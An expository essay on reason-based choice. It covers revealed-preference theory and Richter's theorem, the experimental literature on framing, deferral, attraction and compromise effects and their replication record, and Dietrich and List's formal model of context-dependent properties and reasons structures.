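# Reason-Based Choice: How Agents Weigh Considerations and Why Context Matters

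## Choices, preferences and reasons

Reason-based choice is an account that explains an agent's choices by the properties of the options that the agent cares about, and by how the agent ranks bundles of those properties. The idea took shape in experiments that Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky ran in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Franz Dietrich and Christian List later gave it a general mathematical form, which they also used to represent moral theories. Other researchers have tried to build artificial agents that act on moral reasons, but most of those agents use a different formal theory of reasons, developed by the philosopher John Horty.

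The account responds to the classical theory of rational choice, the standard picture in economics. In the classical theory, an agent has a preference relation, which ranks the options, and always takes the highest-ranked option available. (If outcomes are uncertain, the agent also has beliefs and takes the option with the best expected result, but the logic is much the same.) The theory does not include reasons. If someone takes an apple instead of a banana, its only explanation is that she prefers apples to bananas.

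### Choice functions and the rankings behind them

The definitions below follow *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016). X is a set of options, which are things the agent can choose, described independently of how the agent sees them. A choice context is a situation in which the agent chooses from the options available. Contexts may include other features, such as wording or a default, but in the classical theory a context K is just a set of available options. A choice function C assigns to each context K the option the agent chooses, written C(K), or the set of chosen options if several tie.

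Suppose X contains an apple, a banana and a coconut. That gives seven contexts: the full basket, three pairs and three single fruits. An agent takes the apple whenever there is one, takes the banana from {banana, coconut}, and takes a lone fruit when it is all there is. One ranking reproduces all seven choices: apple above banana above coconut. Choices like these are rationalisable, which means that they always pick the best available options according to one fixed preference relation over options. In symbols, C is rationalisable if there is a relation ≿ on X (read "x ≿ y" as "x is at least as good as y") such that, for every context K,

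C(K) = {x ∈ K : x ≿ y for all y ∈ K}.

If the agent still takes the apple from the full basket but instead takes the banana from {apple, banana}, no preference relation fits both choices. The first choice requires the apple to be at least as good as each of the three fruits, so the apple would also have to be among the fruits chosen from the pair.

In 1971 the economist Marcel Richter proved exactly which choice functions are rationalisable. Write x V y if there is some context in which both x and y are available and the agent chooses x (perhaps along with y). Richter's theorem is that a choice function is rationalisable if and only if it satisfies a condition that Dietrich and List call Revelation Coherence:

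for every context K and every x ∈ K, if x V y for all y ∈ K, then x ∈ C(K).

Suppose an option x is available now. If, for every option y that is also available now, the agent chose x in some context where y was available, then the agent must choose x now. The context can be different for each y.

Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, calls Revelation Coherence the V-axiom and leaves the short proof as an exercise. If some relation ≿ rationalises the choices, then x V y implies x ≿ y, because the agent only chooses options at least as good as everything else available. So an x in K that stands in V to everything in K is at least as good as everything in K, and the agent chooses it. For the other direction, V itself serves as the ranking. Anything the agent chooses from K stands in V to every member of K by definition, and Revelation Coherence guarantees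 that the agent chooses any member of K that stands in V to every member.

The theorem matters because it makes the classical theory testable. Once an observer has settled what the options are, some patterns of choice would refute the hypothesis that a ranking lies behind them. But the test is lenient. In an example adapted from Border, the only contexts are the three pairs that can be formed from an apple, a banana and a coconut. The agent chooses the apple over the banana, the banana over the coconut, and the coconut over the apple. These choices form a cycle but still pass the test, because the definition does not require a preference relation to be transitive. For a complete and transitive ordering, the choices must meet a stronger condition, the congruence axiom, which Richter published in 1966. As Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) explain in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*,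 the axiom requires that if a chain of choices leads from x down to y, the agent may never reveal y to be better than x.

### The polite guest

Amartya Sen's best-known counterexample violates even the lenient condition. A guest at a dinner party likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest piece on offer, so she takes the second largest. She takes the medium slice from {large, medium, small} but the small one from {medium, small}, and no fixed ranking of the slices could produce both choices.

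1. Suppose that it could, and call the ranking ≿.
2. The guest takes the medium slice from {large, medium, small}. So the medium slice is at least as good as everything there: medium ≿ large, medium ≿ medium and medium ≿ small.
3. Take away the large slice. The best slices in {medium, small} are those that are at least as good as both the medium and the small. By step 2 the medium slice qualifies, so C({medium, small}) must contain it.
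4. The guest takes only the small slice. This contradicts step 3, so there is no such ranking.

The argument does not depend on the ranking being transitive or covering every pair of slices, so loosening those requirements would not help. In Richter's terms, the first choice gives medium V medium and medium V small. Revelation Coherence then requires the guest to choose the medium slice when offered only the small and medium ones, but the guest declines it.

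A guest who was indifferent between medium and small might happen to make the same two choices, taking one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Border points to the general difficulty that purchases show which item people took, but not which others they would have been just as happy to take. This guest is not indifferent, though, because she turns down the medium slice every time it is the largest on offer.

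A polite guest who avoids taking the largest slice will choose a small slice over a medium one, but switch to the medium slice when a large one is also offered. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. The two choice functions are formally identical. Most people would still call the diner confused and the guest well-mannered, so the pattern of choices cannot be what distinguishes them.

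A silly choice function can also pass the test that some sensible ones fail. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who takes $1,001 when the alternative is $1 but takes $2 when all three sums are on offer. These choices pass because they fit a ranking of $2 first, $1,001 second and $1 third.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of judging choices by their internal consistency was confused, because nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside it, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. His argument had a precedent in R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 example of a restaurant customer who orders fish when the menu lists only steak and fish, but switches to steak when the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer trusts only good restaurants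 to cook steak, and has found that only good restaurants serve those other dishes.

This customer breaks the same consistency conditions as the guest, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues notice a difference between the two kinds of case. The customer wants a well-cooked steak, a goal that makes sense without any mention of the menu, which is only evidence about the kitchen. The guest, however, wants to avoid taking the largest slice, and that goal cannot be stated without mentioning the other slices. She is the harder case for the classical theory because she would make the same choices even if she knew everything about the cake. A defender of the theory can still redescribe her options, so that a medium slice counts as a different option when it is the largest on the plate. People disagree about whether that rescues the theory or leaves it without content.

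### Three complaints against the classical theory

On his project page, *Reasons, rationality, and choice*, List describes standard decision theory as "at most, a simplified account" of how individuals decide. He and Dietrich have three complaints about it, some stronger than others.

Empirically, people often choose in ways that no ranking of the options fits. They reverse a choice when someone rewords the same two options, they settle for the first option that is good enough, and they join an insurance scheme or not depending on whether they have to opt in or opt out. Dietrich and List classify these as cases of bounded rationality. They classify the polite guest as a case of sophisticated rationality, along with a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures and against it if they have not.

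How serious a problem this is for the classical theory depends on how the theory is used. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that economists use consistency conditions both to predict behaviour and to set standards that a rational agent ought to meet. Someone who uses the theory only as a standard can accept framing effects, since people often fall short of standards. The guest and the professor are harder to accommodate, because it's hard to say what either of them has done wrong. The classical theory provides no way to distinguish them from people who were swayed by the wording of a question.

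The second complaint is that preferences explain too little. If someone asks why you went into teaching rather than banking, "Because I preferred it" is true but tells them almost nothing. A better answer might be that you saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, saw banking as a way to make money and support the economic status quo, and cared more about the first two things than the last two. The problem gets worse if preferences are nothing more than choices, as many economists hold. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Dietrich and List call that kind of explanation circular because it explains choices by choices.

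An economist who treats preferences as only a summary of choices can fairly reply that she never meant them to explain those choices. That position is consistent, but it means she can't say that anyone did anything *because* of a preference. The reason-based account also leaves something unexplained, such as why someone cares more about learning than about money. It goes one level deeper than an explanation based on preferences, but it isn't complete. I don't think this is much of an objection, since every explanation stops somewhere.

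The third complaint is that the theory cannot predict choices involving new options. A preference relation inferred from past choices covers only the options in those choices. Someone who has watched our fruit-eater choose from each pair can predict that she will take the apple from the full basket, but not whether she would still take it if a mango were added. Dietrich and List call this "postdicting", because the theory recovers the choices that went into it. This is a fair criticism of the bare theory, though less so of economics as a whole. As they acknowledge, Kelvin Lancaster and William Gorman had long before proposed that consumers' preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics, and new goods can share those characteristics.

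### Motivating and normative reasons

All three complaints lead to reasons, but "reason" has more than one meaning. A motivating reason is what moved the agent to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be what moves her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax.

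Motivating and normative reasons can each occur without the other. In an example from *Reasons and motivation* (Parfit, 1997), a man jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief, so he has a motivating reason to jump but no normative reason. If he also hasn't noticed that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump that doesn't motivate him.

Many philosophers add a third category, reasons that merely explain an action. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She has in fact been faithful, so what explains the killing is the fact that he *believes* she has not. The category is also useful in choice theory. An employee may stay in an insurance scheme because the form enrolled her by default, without ever considering the default a point in the scheme's favour. The default helps explain her choice, but it would be misleading to call it her reason.

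Dietrich and List's theory of choice is about what motivates agents, not whether they care about the right things, so even the corrupt Chancellor's choices can have a sound reason-based explanation. Normative reasons are part of the moral version of the theory, which is about what properties make an act permissible.

A reason-based explanation adds an account of how the agent sees the options. It attributes to her a reasons structure, which consists of the properties she cares about in each context and a single ranking of bundles of those properties. Suppose the guest cares about a slice's size and whether it is the largest on offer. She ranks any slice that is not the largest above any slice that is, and otherwise prefers more cake to less. She takes the medium slice from three, but takes the small one when only the small and medium are offered, because the medium is then the largest. Her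 ranking of these two slices has reversed even though her ranking of bundles is unchanged. The explanation also covers cases she has never met. If a huge slice is added to the original three, she should take the large one. Defending the diner who switched to brownies in the same way would require a property that explains his switch, and the arrival of crème caramel doesn't obviously supply one.

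## Experiments on how reasons shape choice

The polite guest is invented, but there is evidence, mainly from psychology, that real people look for reasons when they choose. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) brought much of it together in *Reason-based choice*. They proposed that someone facing a hard choice looks for reasons, or constructs them, to settle the conflict and to justify the decision to herself and others. On this view, a student choosing between a cheap flat and one close to campus looks for a good argument for one of them, rather than working out a total value for each and taking the flat with the higher total.

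Shafir and colleagues acknowledged that almost anything can count as a reason, so anyone can find a reason for any decision after the fact. Asking people why they chose something doesn't solve this problem, because people are sometimes unaware of what moved them and give spurious explanations. The researchers therefore used "reason" for any factor or motive that affects a decision, whether or not the person can name it. This definition covers more than motivating reasons, since it could include a default that an employee never thought about. Most of their experiments change something that shouldn't affect how good the options are but should affect which reasons come to mind.

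An experiment that Paul Slovic published in 1975 shows why hard choices are useful for studying how reasons shape decisions. One gift package held $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book. The other held a $32 coupon book and some cash, and participants filled in the amount of cash that would make the two packages equally attractive. A week later they chose between the packages. If the packages were equal in value, the choices should have split about evenly, but 88% of participants took the package with more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. Slovic thought they did this because it was easy to justify. But people may also give the more important feature extra weight when they choose than when they fill in a missing amount, which would explain the result even if nobody was looking for a justification.

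### Two wordings of the same question

When there are only two options, choosing one should be equivalent to rejecting the other. Shafir (1993) tested this by asking 170 people to imagine being jurors in a sole-custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, an extremely active social life and a lot of work travel. Half the participants decided which parent to award custody to, and 64% chose B. The other half decided which parent to deny custody to, and 55% denied it to B.

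B's percentages added up to 119, significantly more than the 100 expected if the two questions were equivalent. Shafir attributes this to what he calls compatibility. People look for good points when choosing and bad points when rejecting, and B has more of both. He found the same pattern in seven other problems. In one, 67% preferred a holiday resort with gorgeous beaches, very cold water and no nightlife to an unremarkable one, but only 52% kept their booking there when asked which of the two to cancel.

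The custody result has not replicated with its original wording. Many Labs 2, a large replication project from 2018, gave the problem to thousands of people in several countries and found an effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then ran all eight problems with 1,026 online participants. Two problems, both choices between a pair of lotteries, replicated the 1993 results, two showed the opposite effect, and four showed no effect. In the custody problem, the percentages of participants who awarded custody to parent B and who denied it to B added up to 102.

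Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the words had changed their meaning. When they asked people to rate the parents' attributes, several of parent A's supposedly neutral ones, such as average working hours, were rated quite positive. They used the new ratings to choose attributes for two new versions. In the first, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the parent with more good and bad points and 57% denied it to the same parent, so the two percentages added up to 128. In the second, with 564 participants, they added up to 119, the same as in the original study. Shafir and Cheek also reported that their own 2021 replication with the original wording had failed.

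This defence is reasonable but hard to test. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, objected that the 1993 paper gave no ratings for the individual attributes, so nobody can check whether they have changed. They added that if researchers can blame any failure on a change of context, it becomes hard to say what would count against the theory. Shafir and Cheek preregistered both of their new tests, which makes these better evidence than the argument about the old ones. But they did not preregister how they would pick the attributes, so, as Chandrashekar and Feldman point out, it isn't clear whether they settled the selection rules beforehand or afterwards.

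There is also a rival explanation, which Wedell proposed in 1997 under the name accentuation: differences between options matter more when people choose than when they reject. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, argues that it fits the whole record better. One version says that people have to justify a choice more than a rejection, so it still involves reasons. Another says only that rejecting is harder and people do it less accurately. Suppose that (50 + x)% of people prefer option A and that all of them choose accurately. In the rejecting task, noise pulls the share who keep A back towards 50, to (50 + x − r)%. The share who reject A is then (50 − x + r)%, so the total for A is

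(50 + x) + (50 − x + r) = 100 + r.

The more popular option gets a total above 100 even though nobody has weighed its good and bad points differently. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs an option that has more good and bad points but is less popular. One of the eight problems, about two political candidates, came close to this. In the 2021 data, 9% of participants picked the candidate with more good and bad points when asked whom to choose, and 29% kept him when asked whom to reject. Compatibility predicts that he would do better when people choose than when they reject, but he did worse, as accentuation predicts.

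However, noise can't fully explain the results of Shafir and Cheek's first new version. Noise can pull a percentage towards 50 but not past it, so if 71% of people would award custody to a parent, no more than half should deny it to the same parent. In fact 57% did, which is unlikely to happen by chance with around 276 people in each group. Misreading "deny" as "award" could explain this only if most of the group made that mistake. Compatibility therefore seems to be real, but it depends heavily on the materials.

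The best-known example of wording changing a choice is the disease problem, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The effect appeared again across dozens of samples in the first Many Labs project, in 2014, though it was smaller than in the original experiment.

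Shafir and colleagues attribute framing effects like this one to reasons, since different descriptions highlight different aspects of the options. Saving 200 people for certain is a good argument for a programme, but the same outcome described as 400 certain deaths is a good argument against it. This explanation is plausible, but Tversky and Kahneman had already explained the result with a value-based model in which people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. The percentages fit both explanations, so they are much stronger evidence that people have no fixed ranking of the programmes than that reasons drive the choice.

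### Putting off a hard choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children. The shop had two attractive ones, and he found it so difficult to choose between them that he bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Tversky and Shafir looked for the same behaviour in their experiments in *Choice under Conflict* (1992).

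Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% would wait to learn more. When it also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 27% chose the Sony, 27% chose the Aiwa and 46% would wait. A third group saw the Sony beside an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105. The Sony dominated this Aiwa, meaning it was at least as good in every respect and better in some. In this group, 73% chose the Sony, 3% chose the Aiwa and 24% would wait.

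Both additions violated regularity, the condition that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one. If everyone chooses from a fixed ranking, a new option can only draw people away from the old ones. Yet the share who chose to wait, which was already an option, rose by 12 percentage points when the good Aiwa was added. On the reason-based account, the Sony's low price was a good reason to buy it until there was an equally good reason to buy something else. The inferior Aiwa had the opposite effect because it gave people another reason to buy the Sony.

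The extra waiting might be reasonable, because a second bargain suggests there are more bargains around. Tversky and Shafir tried to rule out this explanation in two ways. They offered 80 students the chance to swap a $1.50 payment for a prize worth a little over $2, with no option to wait. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75% swapped. When they could choose either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, only 47% swapped for either.

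In the other experiments, participants first read a list of 12 gambles or 12 flats, so they knew what else was available. They then saw two of them and could either choose one or keep looking, at some cost. The hard version of the gambles paired a 65% chance of $15 with a 30% chance of $35. The easy version replaced the second gamble with a 65% chance of $14. Anyone who maximises value should keep looking at least as often in the easy version, because its best gamble is also available in the hard one. Averaged over gambles and flats, people asked for another option 64% of the time in the hard version and 40% in the easy one.

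These results have not held up well. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reviewed the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in all, some repeating the original experiments directly and others testing the same idea with new materials. They concluded that the replications cast doubt on the earlier findings and that nobody has yet shown a robust link between conflict and deferral. Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 paper, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain this conclusion.

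People may put off decisions for reasons that have little to do with conflict. In the seven experiments of *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, participants deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, whether or not the options conflicted. They did so even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. But importance made no difference in a choice where one option clearly dominated. A decisive argument may still get people to choose, though people who lack one don't reliably wait.

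### Adding an inferior option or an extreme one

The inferior Aiwa is an example of the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when people are also offered one that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first demonstrated the effect in 1982, with hypothetical products. Simonson and Tversky later found it with real ones. Given a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, 36% of 106 people took the pen. When another group of 115 could also choose a less attractive pen, only 2% took that one, but the share taking the Cross pen rose to 46%. That increase fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The result was clearer in a similar experiment with microwave ovens, where the share choosing a $180 Panasonic rose from 43% to 60% when the experimenters added a $200 Panasonic at a smaller discount.

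Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed that adding a third option can push the same choice in either direction. His 372 business students chose between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 one rated 75. The cheaper beer got 31%. When he added a $2.20 beer that was no better than the $1.90 one, the cheaper beer's share rose to 43%. When he instead added a $3.10 beer that was no better than the $2.80 one, the cheapest beer's share fell to 19%.

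The attraction effect was already known by 1989, so any explanation of it was after the fact. Simonson wanted to see whether thinking about reasons could predict a new effect, and he proposed the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one of the set. If you aren't sure whether price or quality matters more, the middle option is easy to defend because it offers some of each. The prediction was risky because a new option usually takes most of its customers from the option it most resembles. Across five kinds of product, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were in the middle, and the gain was significant in 9 of 11 cases.

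Some of these tests used an extra option that participants could read about but not choose. The share choosing a flat six miles away in reasonable condition rose from 50% to 66% when the list also included an unavailable flat that was closer and in worse condition. Nobody could switch to or from the unavailable flat, so it must have changed how participants saw the other two. Simonson and Tversky later reported another example with cameras. People split evenly between Minoltas at $170 and $240, but when a $470 model was also available, 57% of them chose the $240 one. They had already looked at all the cameras, so offering the $470 model didn't tell them anything new.

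It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The kitchen retailer Williams-Sonoma once added a $429 bread maker to a catalogue that already had one for $279, and sales of the cheaper machine almost doubled, but this is only an anecdote because nobody controlled for other changes. Researchers debated the attraction effect more systematically in 2014. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that they could produce it when they described options with numbers, but that it mostly disappeared when people could see or experience the options' qualities. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect only appears if people notice that one option is worse than another and don't already have a strong preference.

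Both sides' findings fit the reason-based account, since people can't use a comparison as a reason unless they notice it. But the findings limit the account's scope, because most real shopping doesn't make one product's superiority as obvious as a table with two numbers per product does.

### Choosing before the news arrives

In another set of experiments, Tversky and Shafir changed only what people knew when they had to decide. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap five-day holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but for $5 they could keep it open for another day. Of 67 students who imagined having passed, 54% would buy the holiday, as would 57% of another 67 who imagined having failed. A third group, of 66, wouldn't get the exam result until the day after the offer expired. Only 32% would buy, and 61% would pay the $5 to wait for the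 result.

Tversky and Shafir call this a disjunction effect. Students who passed can see the holiday as a reward and students who failed can see it as a consolation, but students who don't know yet have no definite reason to go. Waiting would make sense for students who would want the holiday only if they passed, or only if they failed. To check this, Tversky and Shafir showed the pass and fail versions to another 123 students, and two-thirds made the same choice in both. About a third therefore had a use for the information, far fewer than the 61% who would pay for it. However, about 30% would also pay $5 to wait when they already knew the result, so the effect of not knowing is the difference between 30% and 61%.

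The same pattern appeared in a gambling problem. Students imagined that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play it again. Of 98 students, 69% would play again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% would if they didn't yet know which had happened. This conflicts with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who would do something whether or not an event happens should also do it without knowing whether it happens.

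A variation of this problem best tests whether reasons explain the effect. The experimenters added $400 to both outcomes of the first game, so that participants had won either $600 or $300. Losing $100 on the second game would still leave them ahead, so they had the same reason to play whatever the first result was. The effect disappeared, with 75% willing to play after winning $600, 69% after winning $300, and 73% without knowing which they had won. Uncertainty about the first result didn't put people off when they had the same reason to play either way.

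When Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated both problems in 2021 with 890 online participants, they found the holiday effect again but not the gambling effect. If uncertainty doesn't reliably put people off the original gamble, we can learn much less from the finding that it didn't put them off the modified one.

Shafir and Tversky found a related pattern in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Eighty people played a series of these games for real money. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Shafir and Tversky suggest that reasons for competing become more compelling once a player knows the other's move and the payoff depends on the player's own choice alone.

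### Causes of choice or justifications found afterwards

In all of these experiments, the experimenters changed the context and the participants' choices changed. This shows that context affects choice, but not that it does so through reasons. The participants might have responded to the context in some other way, and would have thought of a reason only if asked for one.

Simonson's 1989 experiments came closest to testing this directly. He told some students that their choices were confidential. Others had to put their names on the questionnaire, and he told them that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. If people choose what they can justify, the second group should show larger effects. He summarised the results for the attraction effect with a statistical model in which an option's appeal is

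0.82U + 1.17D + 0.44DJ.

Here U is the value of the option's own features, given how important the student had said they were. D is 1 if the option dominates another one and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the student expected to justify the choice. In a model like this, dominating another option multiplies an option's odds of being chosen over a rival by e^1.17, or about 3.2, for students with confidential questionnaires, and by e^1.61, or about 5, for students who expected to justify their choice.

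Expecting to have to give a reason made the attraction effect stronger, although the effect was already strong when people chose in private. Expecting an evaluation did not clearly strengthen the compromise effect. It did in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main study the difference was only 2.6 percentage points and not significant. Simonson suspected that some students hadn't believed the warning. In a separate study, 100 students judged that choosing a middle option would attract less criticism, but not that it would be easier to justify. Some described people who choose middle options as "wishy washy". This suggests that people may choose the middle option because it is safe, rather than because they have an especially good argument for it.

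Another way to test for reasons is to change them while keeping the options the same. Simonson and colleagues gave business students a questionnaire that showed the previous respondent's answer, supposedly to save paper. That respondent had picked Northwestern's business school over UCLA's. When the respondent gave no explanation, 43% of the students also picked Northwestern. When the respondent had written "I have many relatives in the Chicago area", only 23% did. The researchers concluded that people avoid options that come with a reason they don't share. Another possibility is that an unexplained choice looks like a recommendation, and mentioning the relatives makes it look less like one. A similar experiment avoids this problem. When one cake mix came with an offer to buy a collector's plate, which most buyers didn't want, its share fell from 31% to 14%. Most of those who passed it over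 mentioned not needing the plate.

People's explanations are more informative if they give them while they are still deciding. Simonson asked 23 graduate students to think aloud as they chose, and used the recordings of 21. One student, who was choosing between three supermarkets, had rated distance as far more important than variety and first picked A, the closest. The student then noticed that C was both closer and better stocked than B, announced a change of mind and chose C. The student made this comparison before the final choice, so it can't have been a justification found afterwards. Most students who picked a middle option gave its position as their reason, and they took longer to decide than students who picked an extreme one.

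Thinking aloud may itself encourage people to look for arguments, and 21 students is a small group. Still, several independent kinds of evidence support a reason-based explanation of the attraction effect. The effect grows when people expect to justify their choices, other people find the resulting choices easier to defend, and people sometimes think of the comparison before they choose. Deferral and the custody case lack comparable evidence. The deferral effect itself is now in doubt, and accentuation can explain much of the custody record. Shafir and colleagues did not propose to replace value-based models, and they allowed that some choices come from feelings or habit rather than a search for reasons.

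## How the theory represents reasons and context

Shafir and colleagues used "reason" for any factor that affects a decision. This definition suited their experiments but gives no method for predicting what a person will choose. Dietrich and List turned the idea into a theory that provides one, by treating reasons as properties the agent cares about.

The idea that people want things for their properties comes from the consumer theory of Lancaster and Gorman. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), Lancaster assumed that every good has its characteristics in fixed proportions. Gorman had developed a similar model ten years earlier, in a paper on the quality of eggs that he didn't publish until 1980.

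Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models*, applied the idea to Danish milk, which varies mainly in fat content and in whether it is organic. Suppose a household buys q_k litres of milk k, and each litre contains an amount a_kj of characteristic j. The household then gets a total of

z_j = Σ_k a_kj q_k

of characteristic j, and it cares only about these totals. It follows that the price of any milk the household buys must equal the combined value of that milk's characteristics to the household. For example, suppose an organic milk costs one krone a litre more than an ordinary milk with the same fat content. If a household buys both, it must value the organic characteristic at exactly one krone a litre.

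In this model, a litre of milk contains the same amount of fat whatever else is on the shelf, and the household always values the characteristics in the same way. Dietrich and List relax both assumptions. They let some properties depend on the context, and they let the agent care about different properties in different contexts. They also simplify by assuming that an option either has a property or lacks it, so to represent amounts they need a separate property for each level, such as "big", "medium" and "small".

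### Three kinds of property

Whether an option has a property can depend on what else is on offer. The same slice of cake can be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another, so "being the largest slice on offer" can't be defined as a feature that a slice either has or lacks. That definition does work for "fat-free", which picks out all the fat-free yoghurts.

Dietrich and List define a property as a feature of an option-context pair (x, K), which is an option x considered in a context K. Each property p picks out a set of these pairs, written [p], so "(x, K) ∈ [p]" means that x has p in context K. Two different contexts can offer the same options. For example, a supermarket playing classical music and the same supermarket playing pop music can be two different contexts. A context can also include facts about the agent, such as whether he is drunk.

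This definition gives a test for each kind of property:

- p is an option property if changing the context never makes a difference: for every option x and all contexts K and K′, (x, K) ∈ [p] if and only if (x, K′) ∈ [p].
- p is a context property if changing the option never makes a difference: for all options x and x′ and every context K, (x, K) ∈ [p] if and only if (x′, K) ∈ [p].
- p is a relational property if it fails both of these tests, so that the option and the context can each make a difference.

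In the polite guest example, being a medium slice is an option property, and a large slice being on offer is a context property. Being the largest slice on offer is neither. It isn't an option property, because the medium slice has it in {medium, small} but not in {large, medium, small}. It isn't a context property either, because within {medium, small} the medium slice has it and the small one doesn't.

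The results of these tests depend on which contexts the modeller includes. If the modeller included only one context, every property would pass the test for option properties, because no option could gain or lose a property from one context to another.

Two different properties can also pick out the same pairs. Any food that is 80% fat-free is also 20% fat, but shoppers may respond differently to the two descriptions. Dietrich and List let a modeller treat these as separate properties where the wording matters and as one where it doesn't.

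### From properties to choices

A modeller begins with a set P of properties that might affect the agent's choices. Dietrich and List compare this to picking the variables for a regression. For someone buying yoghurt, P might include being low-fat and being the cheapest on display, and leave out having an odd number of letters on the label. P(x, K) is the bundle of properties in P that the option x has in context K, and P(K) is the bundle of context properties in P that hold in K.

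The modeller then attributes a reasons structure to the agent, which is a pair (M, ≥).

The motivational salience function M assigns to each context K a set M(K) of properties from P. These are the properties the agent cares about in that context, and Dietrich and List call them motivationally salient.

The fundamental preference relation, written ≥, ranks bundles of properties and stays the same across contexts. For two bundles S and T, S ≥ T means the agent considers S at least as good as T, S > T means she considers S better, and S ≡ T means she considers them equally good. The framework places no conditions on this ranking at first, so it need not be transitive or cover every pair of bundles.

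The agent does not see everything about an option. What she sees in context K is the option as perceived, written x_K, which contains only those properties of x that she cares about in K:

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K).

She then chooses the available options whose perceived bundles she ranks highest:

C(K) = {x ∈ K : x_K ≥ y_K for all y ∈ K}.

This formula has the same form as the classical rule, except that the agent compares bundles of properties instead of the options themselves. If her ranking of the bundles is cyclic, there may be no best bundle, and the formula selects no option.

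The rule can be read in two equivalent ways. Either the agent has one fixed ranking and an option can look different to her in different contexts, or the options stay the same and her ranking of them changes with the context. The changing ranking, ≿_K, follows from the fixed ranking, ≥: x ≿_K y if and only if x_K ≥ y_K.

Dietrich and List do put one condition on M. If two contexts have the same context properties, the agent must care about the same properties in both:

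if P(K) = P(K′), then M(K) = M(K′).

Without this condition, a modeller could explain away inconsistencies too easily. If someone took the largest fruit from one basket and a small one from another, the modeller could just say that he cared about size the first time and manners the second. The condition requires the modeller to identify a difference between the contexts that could account for the change.

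The modeller can avoid the condition by adding more context properties to P. For example, she could add "it is Tuesday" and claim that the agent cares about manners only on Tuesdays. But she can check this claim, because it implies that the agent should care about manners again in any other Tuesday context with the same remaining context properties.

### Four people and a basket of fruit

Dietrich and List illustrate the framework with four people choosing from a basket at a dinner party. The basket can contain apples, bananas and chocolate-covered pears, each in up to three sizes. The set P contains five properties. "Big", "medium" and "small" are option properties. "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, which holds when the basket contains at least one chocolate-covered fruit. "Polite" is a relational property, which a fruit has when it is not the last of its kind in the basket.

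Because "chocolate-offering" is the only context property in P, M can take at most two values, one for baskets with chocolate and one for baskets without. The table lists both values for each person, where "sizes" means big, medium and small.

| Person | Cares about, without chocolate | Cares about, with chocolate | Ranking of bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | sizes | sizes | {big} > {medium} > {small} |
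| Pauline | sizes, polite | sizes, polite | {big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small} |
| Coco | nothing | sizes | the same as Bonnie's, plus ∅ ≡ ∅ |
| William | sizes, polite | sizes | the same as Pauline's |

Bonnie always takes one of the largest fruits. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind if she can, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Coco doesn't care which fruit he gets unless there is chocolate in the basket. Then the smell makes him hungry and he takes one of the largest. William has the same manners as Pauline but forgets them when he smells chocolate.

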